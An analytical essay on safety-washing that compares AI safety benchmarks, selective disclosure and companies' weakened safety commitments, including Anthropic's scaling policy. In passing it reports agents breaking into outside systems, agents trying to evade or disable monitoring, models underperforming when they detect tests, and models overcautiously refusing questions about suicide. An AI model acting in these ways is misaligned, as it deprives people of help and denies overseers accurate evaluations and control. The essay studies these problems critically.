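| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
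| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. More capable models were better at recognising right and wrong on ETHICS, but on the sycophancy test they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A developer that published only its ETHICS score could give the impression that its models behaved better, when it had shown only that they knew more about right and wrong.

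Sometimes the result depended on how the researchers calculated the score. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right on 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term, p(1 − p), where p is the chance that an answer is right. If one model is right 95 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent of the time, each with confidence to match, both are perfectly calibrated. But their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24, and since lower is better, the more accurate model appears much better calibrated.

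Ren and colleagues also say that Google DeepMind misused BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ questions lack the information needed to answer them, to test whether a model falls back on stereotypes. Others supply the information, mainly as a comparison. Scores on the second set had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, yet Ren and colleagues say the company presented them as a safety measure. They do not claim that anyone there meant to mislead. They say safety-washing can also arise when people assume that anything a safety team publishes must be about safety, or when researchers describe ordinary capability work as safety to win grants.

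### Whether a property that improves with capability still matters

A safety property can improve with capability and still be worth having. A hospital is better off with a model that makes fewer false statements, whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger training run. The high correlation between TruthfulQA scores and capability is therefore not a good reason to dismiss truthfulness.

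Ren and colleagues accept that more capable models are less likely to cause random accidents, but they argue that safety researchers can do more good by working on problems that persist or get worse as capability grows. They also argue that developers should claim progress on safety only if they have improved it by more than the general growth in capability would have anyway. The same growth, they point out, increases knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, so the overall risk can rise even as truthfulness improves.

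This is a good answer to a developer that claims credit for safety work, but it is less persuasive against one that only reports that its new model makes fewer false statements than the old one. That report may be true and useful to customers. It becomes safety-washing when the developer offers it as evidence that the model is less dangerous overall.

Correlation also does not establish why the scores rise together. The companies with the most capable chat models may also work hardest to make them safe. On TruthfulQA, however, the correlation was still 0.70 among base models, which do not receive the extra training that chat models do, so that training cannot explain most of the correlation.

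A few of the choices probably made the benchmarks look worse than they are. GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, had a correlation of 0.78. But its creators offered it partly as material for experiments on how people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. Such experiments test whether the supervision works, which the model's own score on the questions does not measure. Ren and colleagues reply more generally that researchers often ignore the intended use of a benchmark once it becomes popular, and that it is safer to design tests that cannot reward capability by accident.

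The study's percentages are out of date. It tested models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are far weaker than today's, and a benchmark's correlation can change as models and training methods do. The researchers suspected that some older tests of resistance to trick questions had once measured something distinct but had since become ordinary capability tests. They recommended rechecking the correlations as new training techniques appear. A developer that publishes a safety score could calculate the correlation for its own recent models and publish it next to the score.

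### What refusal rates miss

Tests of whether a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards, had low correlations with capability. That makes them harder to pass just by training a bigger model. But Ren and colleagues warned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. For example, a common safety measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A developer can raise it by making the model decline more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

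Anthropic criticised this measure in a research paper published on 13 November 2026. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes the paper's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. Such a model could do well on a refusal test and still fail a person in distress, who may need empathy and help finding human support. In cybersecurity, a model should withhold instructions for an attack but explain how an organisation can defend itself. Anthropic recommended measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, because a developer can easily improve one by making the other worse.

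The paper's other main criticism was of the single-prompt test, which grades a model's answer to one request, whereas real users can continue the conversation. In Anthropic's example, someone planning a romance scam pretends to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question sounds harmless, and only the whole conversation shows that the user is looking for vulnerable people to exploit.

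Small failure rates also add up over a long conversation. If a model had a 99 per cent chance of answering each message safely, and each answer were independent of the others, it would get through a 20-message conversation without a failure only about 82 per cent of the time. A determined user would probably cause failures more often, because he can learn from each refusal and change his approach. Anthropic tests this by having a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

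Even a long conversation tests only what a model does when somebody asks it for something. When OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, the harm came from what they did while carrying out a task, which a refusal rate would not have measured. According to Kumari, OpenAI published work in October 2026 on testing its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including some in which advanced agents tried to evade or disable the monitoring. This is closer to process safety because it tests whether a safeguard works before it is needed to prevent a serious accident.

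Better tests can still give misleading scores. Anthropic warned that a model may have seen the questions during training, or may use a shortcut to pass without behaving as the test intends. Developers increasingly use AI models to grade the answers, since there are too many conversations for people to read. These models may give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer, and may pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning.

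Anthropic had reported a related weakness in August, when it tested how well an AI model could judge proposals for safety research. The model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Judging a proposal is a different task from spotting a harmful answer, so the figure is not an error rate for safety tests. But a developer that publishes a pass rate from an automated judge should also have people check a sample of the conversations, and should report how often they agreed with the judge.

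## Publishing good results and withholding bad ones

A company that runs many tests can mislead people by choosing which results to publish, a practice called selective disclosure. Every figure in its report may be accurate and measure the right danger, even though the unpublished figures would have changed the reader's mind. This is hard to catch because checking the published figures does not reveal what the company left out.

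Between 1995 and 2003, some American electricity companies reported cuts in greenhouse gases through a voluntary federal programme. They could report either for the whole company or for individual projects, so a company could report its successful projects and omit its total emissions. Companies in the programme reported cuts while their total emissions rose, whereas companies outside it reduced theirs. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) cite this case in *Greenwash* as a clear example of greenwash, which they define as publishing good news about a company's environmental or social record without fully disclosing the bad. This definition is narrower than the one Lyon later wrote with Montgomery because it covers only what a company leaves out.

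### Who publishes everything, something or nothing

Lyon and Maxwell built a model of when a company would publish good results and withhold bad ones. The company has two activities, and each may turn out well or badly for the environment. When the manager reports publicly, he may or may not know how each one turned out. He wants investors to value the company as highly as possible. He can withhold a result, but he can't lie, because outsiders can verify anything he publishes.

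If a company publishes one success and nothing else, an activist investigates. If she finds that the company also knew of a failure, she runs a campaign that costs it money. She leaves a company that publishes nothing alone, because it has not claimed any success.

The manager has a difficult choice only when he knows of one success and one failure. In an invented example, a success adds 100 to the company's value, a failure adds nothing, and the manager has a 50 per cent chance of knowing each result. The expected penalty for hiding a failure is 40, which is the cost of a campaign multiplied by the chance that one happens.

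Suppose investors know that each activity has a 60 per cent chance of success. When the company reports a single success, they have to consider two explanations:

- The manager knows only that result. The chance of this is 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the company is worth 100 for the known success plus 60 for the unknown activity, or 160.
- The manager knows both results and is hiding a failure. The chance of this is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12, and the company is worth 100.

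Investors therefore value the company at (0.30 × 160 + 0.12 × 100) / 0.42, or about 143. After the expected penalty, the manager gets 103 by hiding the failure and 100 by admitting it, so he hides it. The same calculation gives different results for companies with better or worse prospects. In each row of this table, investors correctly anticipate what the company will do.

| Chance that each activity succeeds | Value if it publishes both results | Value if it publishes only the success | Value if it publishes nothing | What it does |
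|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 22 | Publishes both |
| 60% | 100 | 103 | 86 | Publishes only the success |
| 90% | 100 | 150 | 155 | Publishes nothing |

The weakest company can be honest because investors already expected it to fail. Admitting a failure does it little harm, and a success is welcome news. The strongest company gains little from announcing a success that everyone expected, and a failure would do it a lot of damage. The company in the middle gains both from announcing its successes and from withholding its failures, so it takes the risk.

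With no penalty, all three companies would publish only the success. The threat of a campaign therefore makes the weakest company more open and the strongest less so. Raising the expected penalty to 100 would persuade the middle company to publish both results, but the strongest would still say nothing. Lyon and Maxwell warn that activists who attack greenwashing can cause some companies to "clam up", so the public learns less.

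How much the manager is likely to know also matters. Once the penalty outweighs any possible gain from hiding a failure, a company publishes both results if its chance of success is below

1 / (2 − θ)

where θ is the chance that the manager knows each result. If θ is 0.5, the cut-off is 67 per cent. If θ is 0.9, it rises to 91 per cent, and even the strongest company in the table publishes both. Investors no longer believe that a silent manager is merely uninformed, so they treat his silence as bad news.

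This gives companies a reason not to look for bad results. In the model, a company gains nothing by installing a system to monitor its environmental effects, because it could then no longer explain its silence by claiming not to know about them. An AI developer could likewise be tempted to skip a test whose result it might have to explain. Real companies also have reasons to test, such as avoiding accidents.

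The model is greatly simplified. For example, it rules out lying, and the activist follows a fixed rule whatever the company does. Lyon and Maxwell point to some evidence that scrutiny increases disclosure. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental matters in their annual reports, though these longer sections could still be just as selective.

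### Measuring what companies leave out

Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, proposed a way to measure the problem. The study began as a working paper and appeared as a journal article in 2016, with Zhou as a third author. It uses data from Trucost, a firm that estimates the environmental damage companies do. Trucost lists the pollutants and resources that matter in a company's industries, checks which of them the company publishes figures for, and estimates what each one costs society. The measure is then

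selective disclosure = share of relevant indicators disclosed − share of the damage those indicators represent

Suppose ten indicators matter for a company and it publishes eight. If the missing two account for 60 per cent of the damage, the published eight cover only 40 per cent. The gap between the share of indicators published and the share of damage they cover is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and anyone who only counted the indicators would think the company much more open than it is. If the missing two accounted for 5 per cent of the damage, the gap would be 0.8 − 0.95 = −0.15. A negative gap means the company was more forthcoming about its serious effects than about its minor ones.

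Marquis and Toffel applied the measure to 4,750 public companies based in 45 countries, using data from 2004 to 2007. Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective. The difference was greater in countries with more environmental groups per person or stronger civil liberties, though neither factor had a clear effect on its own. Companies in countries with closer ties to the rest of the world were also less selective, although this result disappeared under one alternative statistical method.

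Marquis and Toffel explain the pattern by arguing that heavy polluters expect people to check their claims, especially where activists are numerous and free to speak. The pattern is also consistent with Lyon and Maxwell's model, in which a company with a poor reputation has the least to lose by being honest. But part of the pattern may arise simply because greenhouse gases make up most of the damage in industries such as steel and cement, so a steelmaker can score well by publishing that one figure. Marquis and Toffel adjusted for industry and for whether a country had ratified the Kyoto Protocol on emissions, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

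They also say that companies without a foreign stock market listing engaged in selective disclosure nearly twice as much as companies with one. That is misleading, because the averages were −0.051 for companies without a foreign listing and −0.106 for companies with one. Both are negative, so on average neither group was hiding its worst effects, and companies with a foreign listing were more forthcoming about them.

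The measure also can't distinguish a company that publishes nothing from one that publishes everything. A company that publishes nothing scores zero on both shares, so both companies have a gap of zero. Marquis and Toffel got nearly the same results when they repeated the analysis without the companies that published nothing, so their broad findings don't depend on how the measure treats those companies.

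### What AI developers publish and omit

Applying this measure to a system card would require listing the dangers that matter and estimating how much each contributes to the total risk. Trucost could price the damage from a tonne of greenhouse gas at $31, but there is no agreed figure for the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. If a system card reports on eight of ten dangers, a critic who thinks the missing two carry 60 per cent of the risk would calculate a gap of 0.4, while the developer, who thinks they carry 10 per cent, would calculate −0.1.

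The simpler half of the calculation, the share of items disclosed, can be done for AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they tell the public about their leading models, including training data, computing power, testing, safeguards and use. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

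Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team added indicators, raised the standard for several others, and scored some secretive companies for the first time, including xAI. But a few companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Fourteen companies wrote their own transparency reports for the 2024 edition, and seven did for 2025. The researchers had to assemble the information on the other six, including Anthropic, themselves.

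The details are more useful than the total score, because disclosing how much water a company used in training counts as much toward that score as disclosing its tests for dangerous behaviour. Most companies publish test results for their leading models, but they tend to leave out information an outsider would need to judge those results, such as the exact methods or enough detail to repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions it used to test its model, so a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory. xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about the risks of their models or what they did to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

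Other researchers have found similar gaps. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports that most of the evaluation reports it examined omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that some developers describe a model as scoring above the human average without saying which humans they mean. A model that outscores virologists on questions about viruses is much more concerning than one that outscores first-year students.

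Some omissions are reasonable. Detailed questions about making a pathogen could help someone make one, and once a test is public, later models may learn the answers in training. A developer with such a reason can still say that it ran the test, explain why it is withholding the details, and show them to an outside evaluator.

### Whether the published results support the conclusions

A developer can also publish a worrying result and draw a reassuring conclusion from it. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic often did this. He says the companies reported that their models did well on tests of dangerous abilities, especially in biology and hacking, and usually didn't explain why those results meant the models were safe enough.

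*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives OpenAI's o3 model as an example. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was close to its limit, and it matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have crossed its threshold for high risk. It did not say what test result would have shown that the model had crossed that threshold.

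OpenAI published the results that critics used against it and warned that the threshold was near, so this isn't selective disclosure in Lyon and Maxwell's sense. Its conclusion may have been right, since answering questions about a pathogen is easier than making one. But readers couldn't see how OpenAI got from the scores to that conclusion. If a developer states before testing which score would change its decision, outsiders can check whether it kept to that rule.

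A different weakness is under-elicitation, which means failing to draw out a model's full ability in testing. It can happen when testers give a model poor instructions or too few attempts, and it makes a dangerous model look weaker than it is. Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours, but Stein-Perlman argues that Anthropic had probably under-elicited the model on at least one of the tests. Stein-Perlman adds that the companies shared too little for outsiders to judge how serious the problem was.

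Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since made a related criticism in a blog post, arguing that alignment tests are less reliable than system cards suggest because models can often tell when they are being tested and might deliberately underperform. The post also notes that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, broadly agrees with the developers that the tests are reliable, but is less certain. Specialists who have looked closely at the same kind of evidence therefore disagree about its strength, and a system card that gave only the conclusion would hide that disagreement.

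### Whether a standard form would help

An obvious remedy for selective reporting is to ask all developers the same questions. Readers of Scholl's 2022 post on safety-washing argued about this in connection with the X-Risk Sheet, the questionnaire from Hendrycks's group.

The critic who had compared the sheet to a student ethics form cited a completed one, attached to a paper on using AI to forecast events. According to the sheet, better forecasts could help political leaders settle questions of fact and so leave humanity better prepared for the turbulence AI might bring. He thought researchers could make a case this general for almost any AI paper, whether or not it reduced the danger. He had himself spent about two years building a forecasting platform before deciding that the work did not matter much for alignment.

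The defender replied that the researchers would have published the paper anyway and told colleagues and funders that it was relevant to safety. In conversation, researchers can adjust their story to suit the listener, whereas a written answer is the same for everyone. A researcher whose paper mainly makes AI more capable has to admit it on the form or write a strained argument that others can criticize.

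Both were partly right. The sheet did give the critic a written claim to attack, but "could help" is so loose that no evidence would refute it. The defender also conceded that the sheets would be useless if funders only checked that the boxes were filled in. He would have worried if every conference required one, and preferred to limit them to papers that claimed to be about safety or sought safety funding.

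System cards now raise the same issue. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a "safety card" for models that anyone can download. Much of the card is checkboxes, such as whether people or another AI model supplied the feedback used in training. Developers would also list known failures and gaps in testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which gathers published test results into a common format, states that the format does not determine whether a score is good enough for safety. A developer could fill in every field of such a form and still have a dangerous model.

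A tick-box question can be useful if a false answer would be easy to expose. "Did people check the AI feedback, and what share of it?" has a definite answer, unlike the open-ended "How does this work reduce risk?" The most useful question for detecting selective disclosure would be which tests the developer ran but did not report. Someone other than the developer also needs to write the questions. Marquis and Toffel's measure works only because Trucost, not the company, decides which indicators are relevant.

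### Companies that go quiet

A reporting form has no effect on a company that declines to fill it in. Environmentalists call it "greenhushing" when a company keeps quiet about its environmental work to avoid accusations of greenwashing. Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts this behavior from companies with good reputations.

The evidence that companies do this is suggestive but thin. Lyon and Maxwell cite interviews with CSR managers by Peloza in 2005. Many of the managers feared that publicity about their programmes would look self-serving, and many said they did little or no publicity. Lyon and Maxwell also cite Delmas, who found in 2000 that many American companies had decided against a standard environmental management system because they wanted to limit public access to internal information. The managers' reluctance is closer to greenhushing, though the companies in Delmas's research may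 have had something to hide.

Lyon and Maxwell's main example of unequal criticism is BP. At the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg, activists gave BP a mock award for its "Beyond Petroleum" campaign. They gave less attention to Exxon, which had loudly questioned climate change for years. This is only one comparison, and later criticism of ExxonMobil has more than offset this difference. Still, judging oil companies by the gap between their promises and spending has a similar problem, since BP did worst on that measure partly because it had promised most.

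No study seems to have tested whether the AI developers that publish most also attract the most criticism. Stein-Perlman's critique fits the idea, since he could examine the reasoning of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic only because they had published it. But these three companies also make some of the most capable and widely used models, so they would probably attract more criticism than others however much they published. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare developers of similar size and prominence that disclose different amounts.

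The Transparency Index suggests that publishing more can also bring praise. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and the researchers singled it out as a good example, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. The large developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, the wish to avoid embarrassment leads them to publish something, but not necessarily the results that matter most.

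If critics attack a developer for admitting that a test went badly and ignore a competitor that reports no tests, both companies will learn to publish less. It would make more sense to criticise the competitor more harshly, and to save the accusation of safety-washing for a developer that knew of a bad result and published only the good ones. Laws that require disclosure go further because they don't let developers stay silent.

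## Commitments that are withdrawn when they become costly

A company that makes a promise immediately gets credit from customers, recruits and officials that it would not get by saying nothing about its plans. The promise becomes a burden only later, when it requires something the company would rather not do. If the company can change the promise before then, it may never have to follow through.

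As an invented example, suppose a promise brings a company goodwill worth 10, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the company will later have to act on it at a cost of 100. Breaking the promise would cost 20 in lost trust. If the company has to choose, it will break the promise, because losing 20 is better than losing 100. Making the promise still pays, since the goodwill of 10 is more than the expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6. The loss of trust would have to exceed about 33 to make an empty promise unprofitable, and 100 to make the company keep it. A company that made the promise sincerely would have the same incentive to break it, so its initial sincerity is a poor guide to what it will do.

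Some features of a promise make it easier to abandon. If the deadline is ten years away, different managers will probably be in charge by then. If the terms are undefined, the company can decide later what it promised. If the promise depends on what competitors do, the company can blame them for its withdrawal, and if it reserves a right to amend, it can rewrite the promise without technically breaking it. These features also have legitimate uses, because nobody can write detailed rules for technology that doesn't exist yet.

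### BP's production target

In August 2020, BP said it would cut its oil and gas production by 40 per cent by 2030, from about 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2019 to about 1.5 million. No other major oil company had promised a cut on that scale. The pandemic had pushed oil prices down, which made future production look less valuable. Li and colleagues' ratings gave companies a point for pledges of this kind, so BP could earn credit nearly ten years before the deadline.

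Prices rose sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and BP made a record profit of nearly $28 billion that year. In February 2023 it reduced its planned cut in output to 25 per cent, which would leave output at about 2 million barrels a day in 2030. Bernard Looney, then chief executive, said people needed secure and affordable energy as well as lower-carbon energy.

His successor, Murray Auchincloss, abandoned the cut in February 2025. BP now planned to produce 2.3 million to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, only 4 to 12 per cent below the 2019 figure and roughly what it was already producing. It raised annual spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion and cut planned spending on low-carbon businesses by more than $5 billion a year. Auchincloss said BP had gone "too far, too fast" and that its optimism about a quick transition had been misplaced. BP's shares had lagged behind those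 of its rivals, and the activist investor Elliott Management had bought a stake.

BP's reasons may have been sincere, since demand for oil did hold up better than BP had expected. But a promise to produce less oil matters most when oil is profitable, because a company will cut unprofitable production anyway. BP weakened its target soon after keeping it became expensive, and dropped it five years before the deadline. Because BP had given exact figures, everyone could see how much it had weakened its commitment.

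### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It required Anthropic to protect its models better against theft and misuse as they became more capable of causing a catastrophe, and to pause if they advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic (2023) also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, and expected the requirements for the next level to be "difficult, binding constraints".

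In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. *RSPs are pauses done right*, by an Anthropic researcher, presented such policies as the concrete proposal that campaigners for an AI pause lacked.

The wording of the first policy changed considerably over the next two and a half years, across the 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

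| Version | On stopping | On competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fall behind | Other companies' dangerous models are no excuse; Anthropic might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe |
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival reaches a danger threshold without equivalent protection |
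| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause; of its recommendations for the whole industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its rivals |

The public commitment was in the policy's first sentence, while the competitor clause was in a footnote from 2024 onwards. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point out that this footnote had already made the whole policy conditional. They add that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

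Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises a delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. "Highly capable" means, for now, that the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay until its own protection was as good as theirs.

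These are the situations in which a delay would hurt Anthropic least. It promises no delay in a close race against careless rivals, where stopping would hurt it most. Anthropic would answer that stopping would also do the least good in such a race. The policy has also changed what happens when the facts are unclear. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic kept its strict safeguards unless it decided that a rival's conduct justified lowering them. Now the promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack enough information to tell.

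### Changes made as the thresholds approached

Some smaller revisions came shortly before the old wording would have mattered. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3 protection. It dropped that promise in March 2025 and began using ASL-3 safeguards two months later. It said this was because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. By then it had described some of the more dangerous capabilities, but it never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

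In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may be right, but a company should expect people to doubt its reasons when it decides a protection is unnecessary just as that protection becomes required.

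The 2025 policy also had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company had to treat a model as having crossed this threshold unless it could show otherwise. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that showing this was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one.

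The old threshold would not have forced a pause by itself. It required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same material. The change therefore freed the company from less than the dates suggest, although it no longer has to argue that this risk is acceptably low.

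Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* pointed to another possible motive, the Pentagon's threat at the time to Anthropic's $200 million defence contract. A source familiar with the matter denied that the timing was connected to the threat.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, the company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone, since the research organisation RAND had described the strictest of RAND's own security levels for model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher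 levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

The policy itself adds that a pause by only some developers could leave the world more dangerous than if nobody had paused. If a careful developer pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. The developer that paused also falls behind, so it can do less research on the most advanced models and has less influence over how others behave.

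Whether that is true depends on how much safer Anthropic is than the companies that would overtake it, and on how others would react. Williams and Freund thought a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic believed the danger was serious, and could have prompted governments or rivals to act. Any developer that thinks its rivals are less careful can also make Anthropic's argument. If they all accept it, none will pause, even if they would all prefer a general halt.

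Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and some critics therefore thought the change premature. But waiting could have been worse, because a company that rewrites its rules during a crisis has less time to explain itself and more reason to interpret the evidence in its own favour. Williams and Freund similarly argue that the old footnote would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its own contribution to the danger was small. They disliked the new policy at first, partly because it made the release of a dangerous model more likely, but came to prefer an honest statement to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep.

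### Whether the problem was foreseeable

Many critics replied that AI developers were already competing in 2023. The argument against pausing unilaterally was also familiar that year, when the post *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* warned that a pause in the West alone would have ambiguous effects on catastrophic risk.

The first version of the policy is the best evidence that Anthropic had already considered and largely rejected the argument it later accepted in 2026. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels should not take account of the dangers of other companies' models, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". It also considered what to do if a rival were reckless, and decided to keep its rules in all but an extreme emergency.

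Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and is married to Anthropic's president, defended the change in a post called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and in the discussion below it. He said he had always expected such policies to change a lot and to work mainly by leading to regulation. He had also written before the rewrite that early voluntary commitments could include escape clauses for competition. In his view, the political outlook had changed, and far fewer people in power than he had hoped were willing to slow AI down to make it safe.

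This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Karnofsky personally misled anyone, and one of his sharpest critics accepted that Karnofsky had been clear with him. That critic also said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He objected that a company hasn't committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another commenter thought people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky suspected this was partly true but had seen few specific examples.

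The critics also disagreed about what people could have foreseen. One called the pressure to abandon the promise "completely obvious from day one", while another doubted that most people would have predicted it. Both could be right, since specialists knew more about the industry than an ordinary job applicant. Anthropic did foresee competition, but in 2023 it was less certain that governments would fail to act. If the promise depended on governments acting, Anthropic should have said so next to the promise, where readers would have seen it.

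### Similar clauses at other developers

Other developers have also made some of their safeguards depend on their rivals. In May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself. The frameworks that followed left considerable room for exceptions.

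In December 2023, OpenAI said it would release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and continue developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its protection stronger than the other developer's. Those conditions make the clause harder to abuse than Anthropic's footnote, in which Anthropic promised openness about the overall risk but did not set a minimum level of protection.

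Google DeepMind made more cautious commitments from the start. In its 2024 framework, it said only that it might put development on hold in response to a dangerous model. In February 2025 it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic made a similar division a year later.

In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. If another company's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own did not uniquely enable it. Anthropic had rejected that reasoning in 2023. Meta also promised to protect such a model from theft only as far as it judged technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

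The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, all four companies had weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. But Google DeepMind had less to withdraw than Anthropic, because its framework had never firmly promised to pause.

### Promises that stayed in place

A company can also leave a promise in place and do little to keep it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration. Seven companies made them first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping them.

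The average score was just over half of the available points. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means a company showed the public no evidence, not that it left its models unprotected. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about security, since details could help a thief. But they could name the standard they follow or the firm that audits them without revealing much. If they don't, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is keeping its promise privately or has forgotten it.

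The scope of the commitments also makes them harder to enforce. The July version applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so a signatory that never built one would have had little to do. The September version compared each company's new models with its own most advanced one, and so covered companies behind the frontier too. The companies also meant to follow the commitments only until regulation covered the same issues, so none of them had to meet a particular deadline.

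### Whether talk can create practice

A promise a company has not yet kept may still do some good. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue in *CSR as aspirational talk* that announcing an ideal can help bring it about. Employees can cite the announcement when they ask for money or time, and outsiders can use it to embarrass the company. If critics insist that words always match present conduct, companies may promise only what they already do.

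Karnofsky had hoped for something similar. He wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of his goals was to create "forcing functions", rules that make a company work urgently on safety because it can't proceed until the work is done. Anthropic says this happened with ASL-3. To meet its own deployment standard, it developed classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block any that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

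This is the company's own account, and Anthropic might have built the classifiers anyway to protect its reputation. But the difference between the levels supports the theory. Anthropic had described ASL-3 in detail and expected to need it within a year or two, and it put the safeguards in place. It left ASL-4 vague, expected to need it later, and then dropped it. ASL-3 was also easier to meet, so we can't tell whether Anthropic kept that commitment because it was detailed and near-term or because it was easier.

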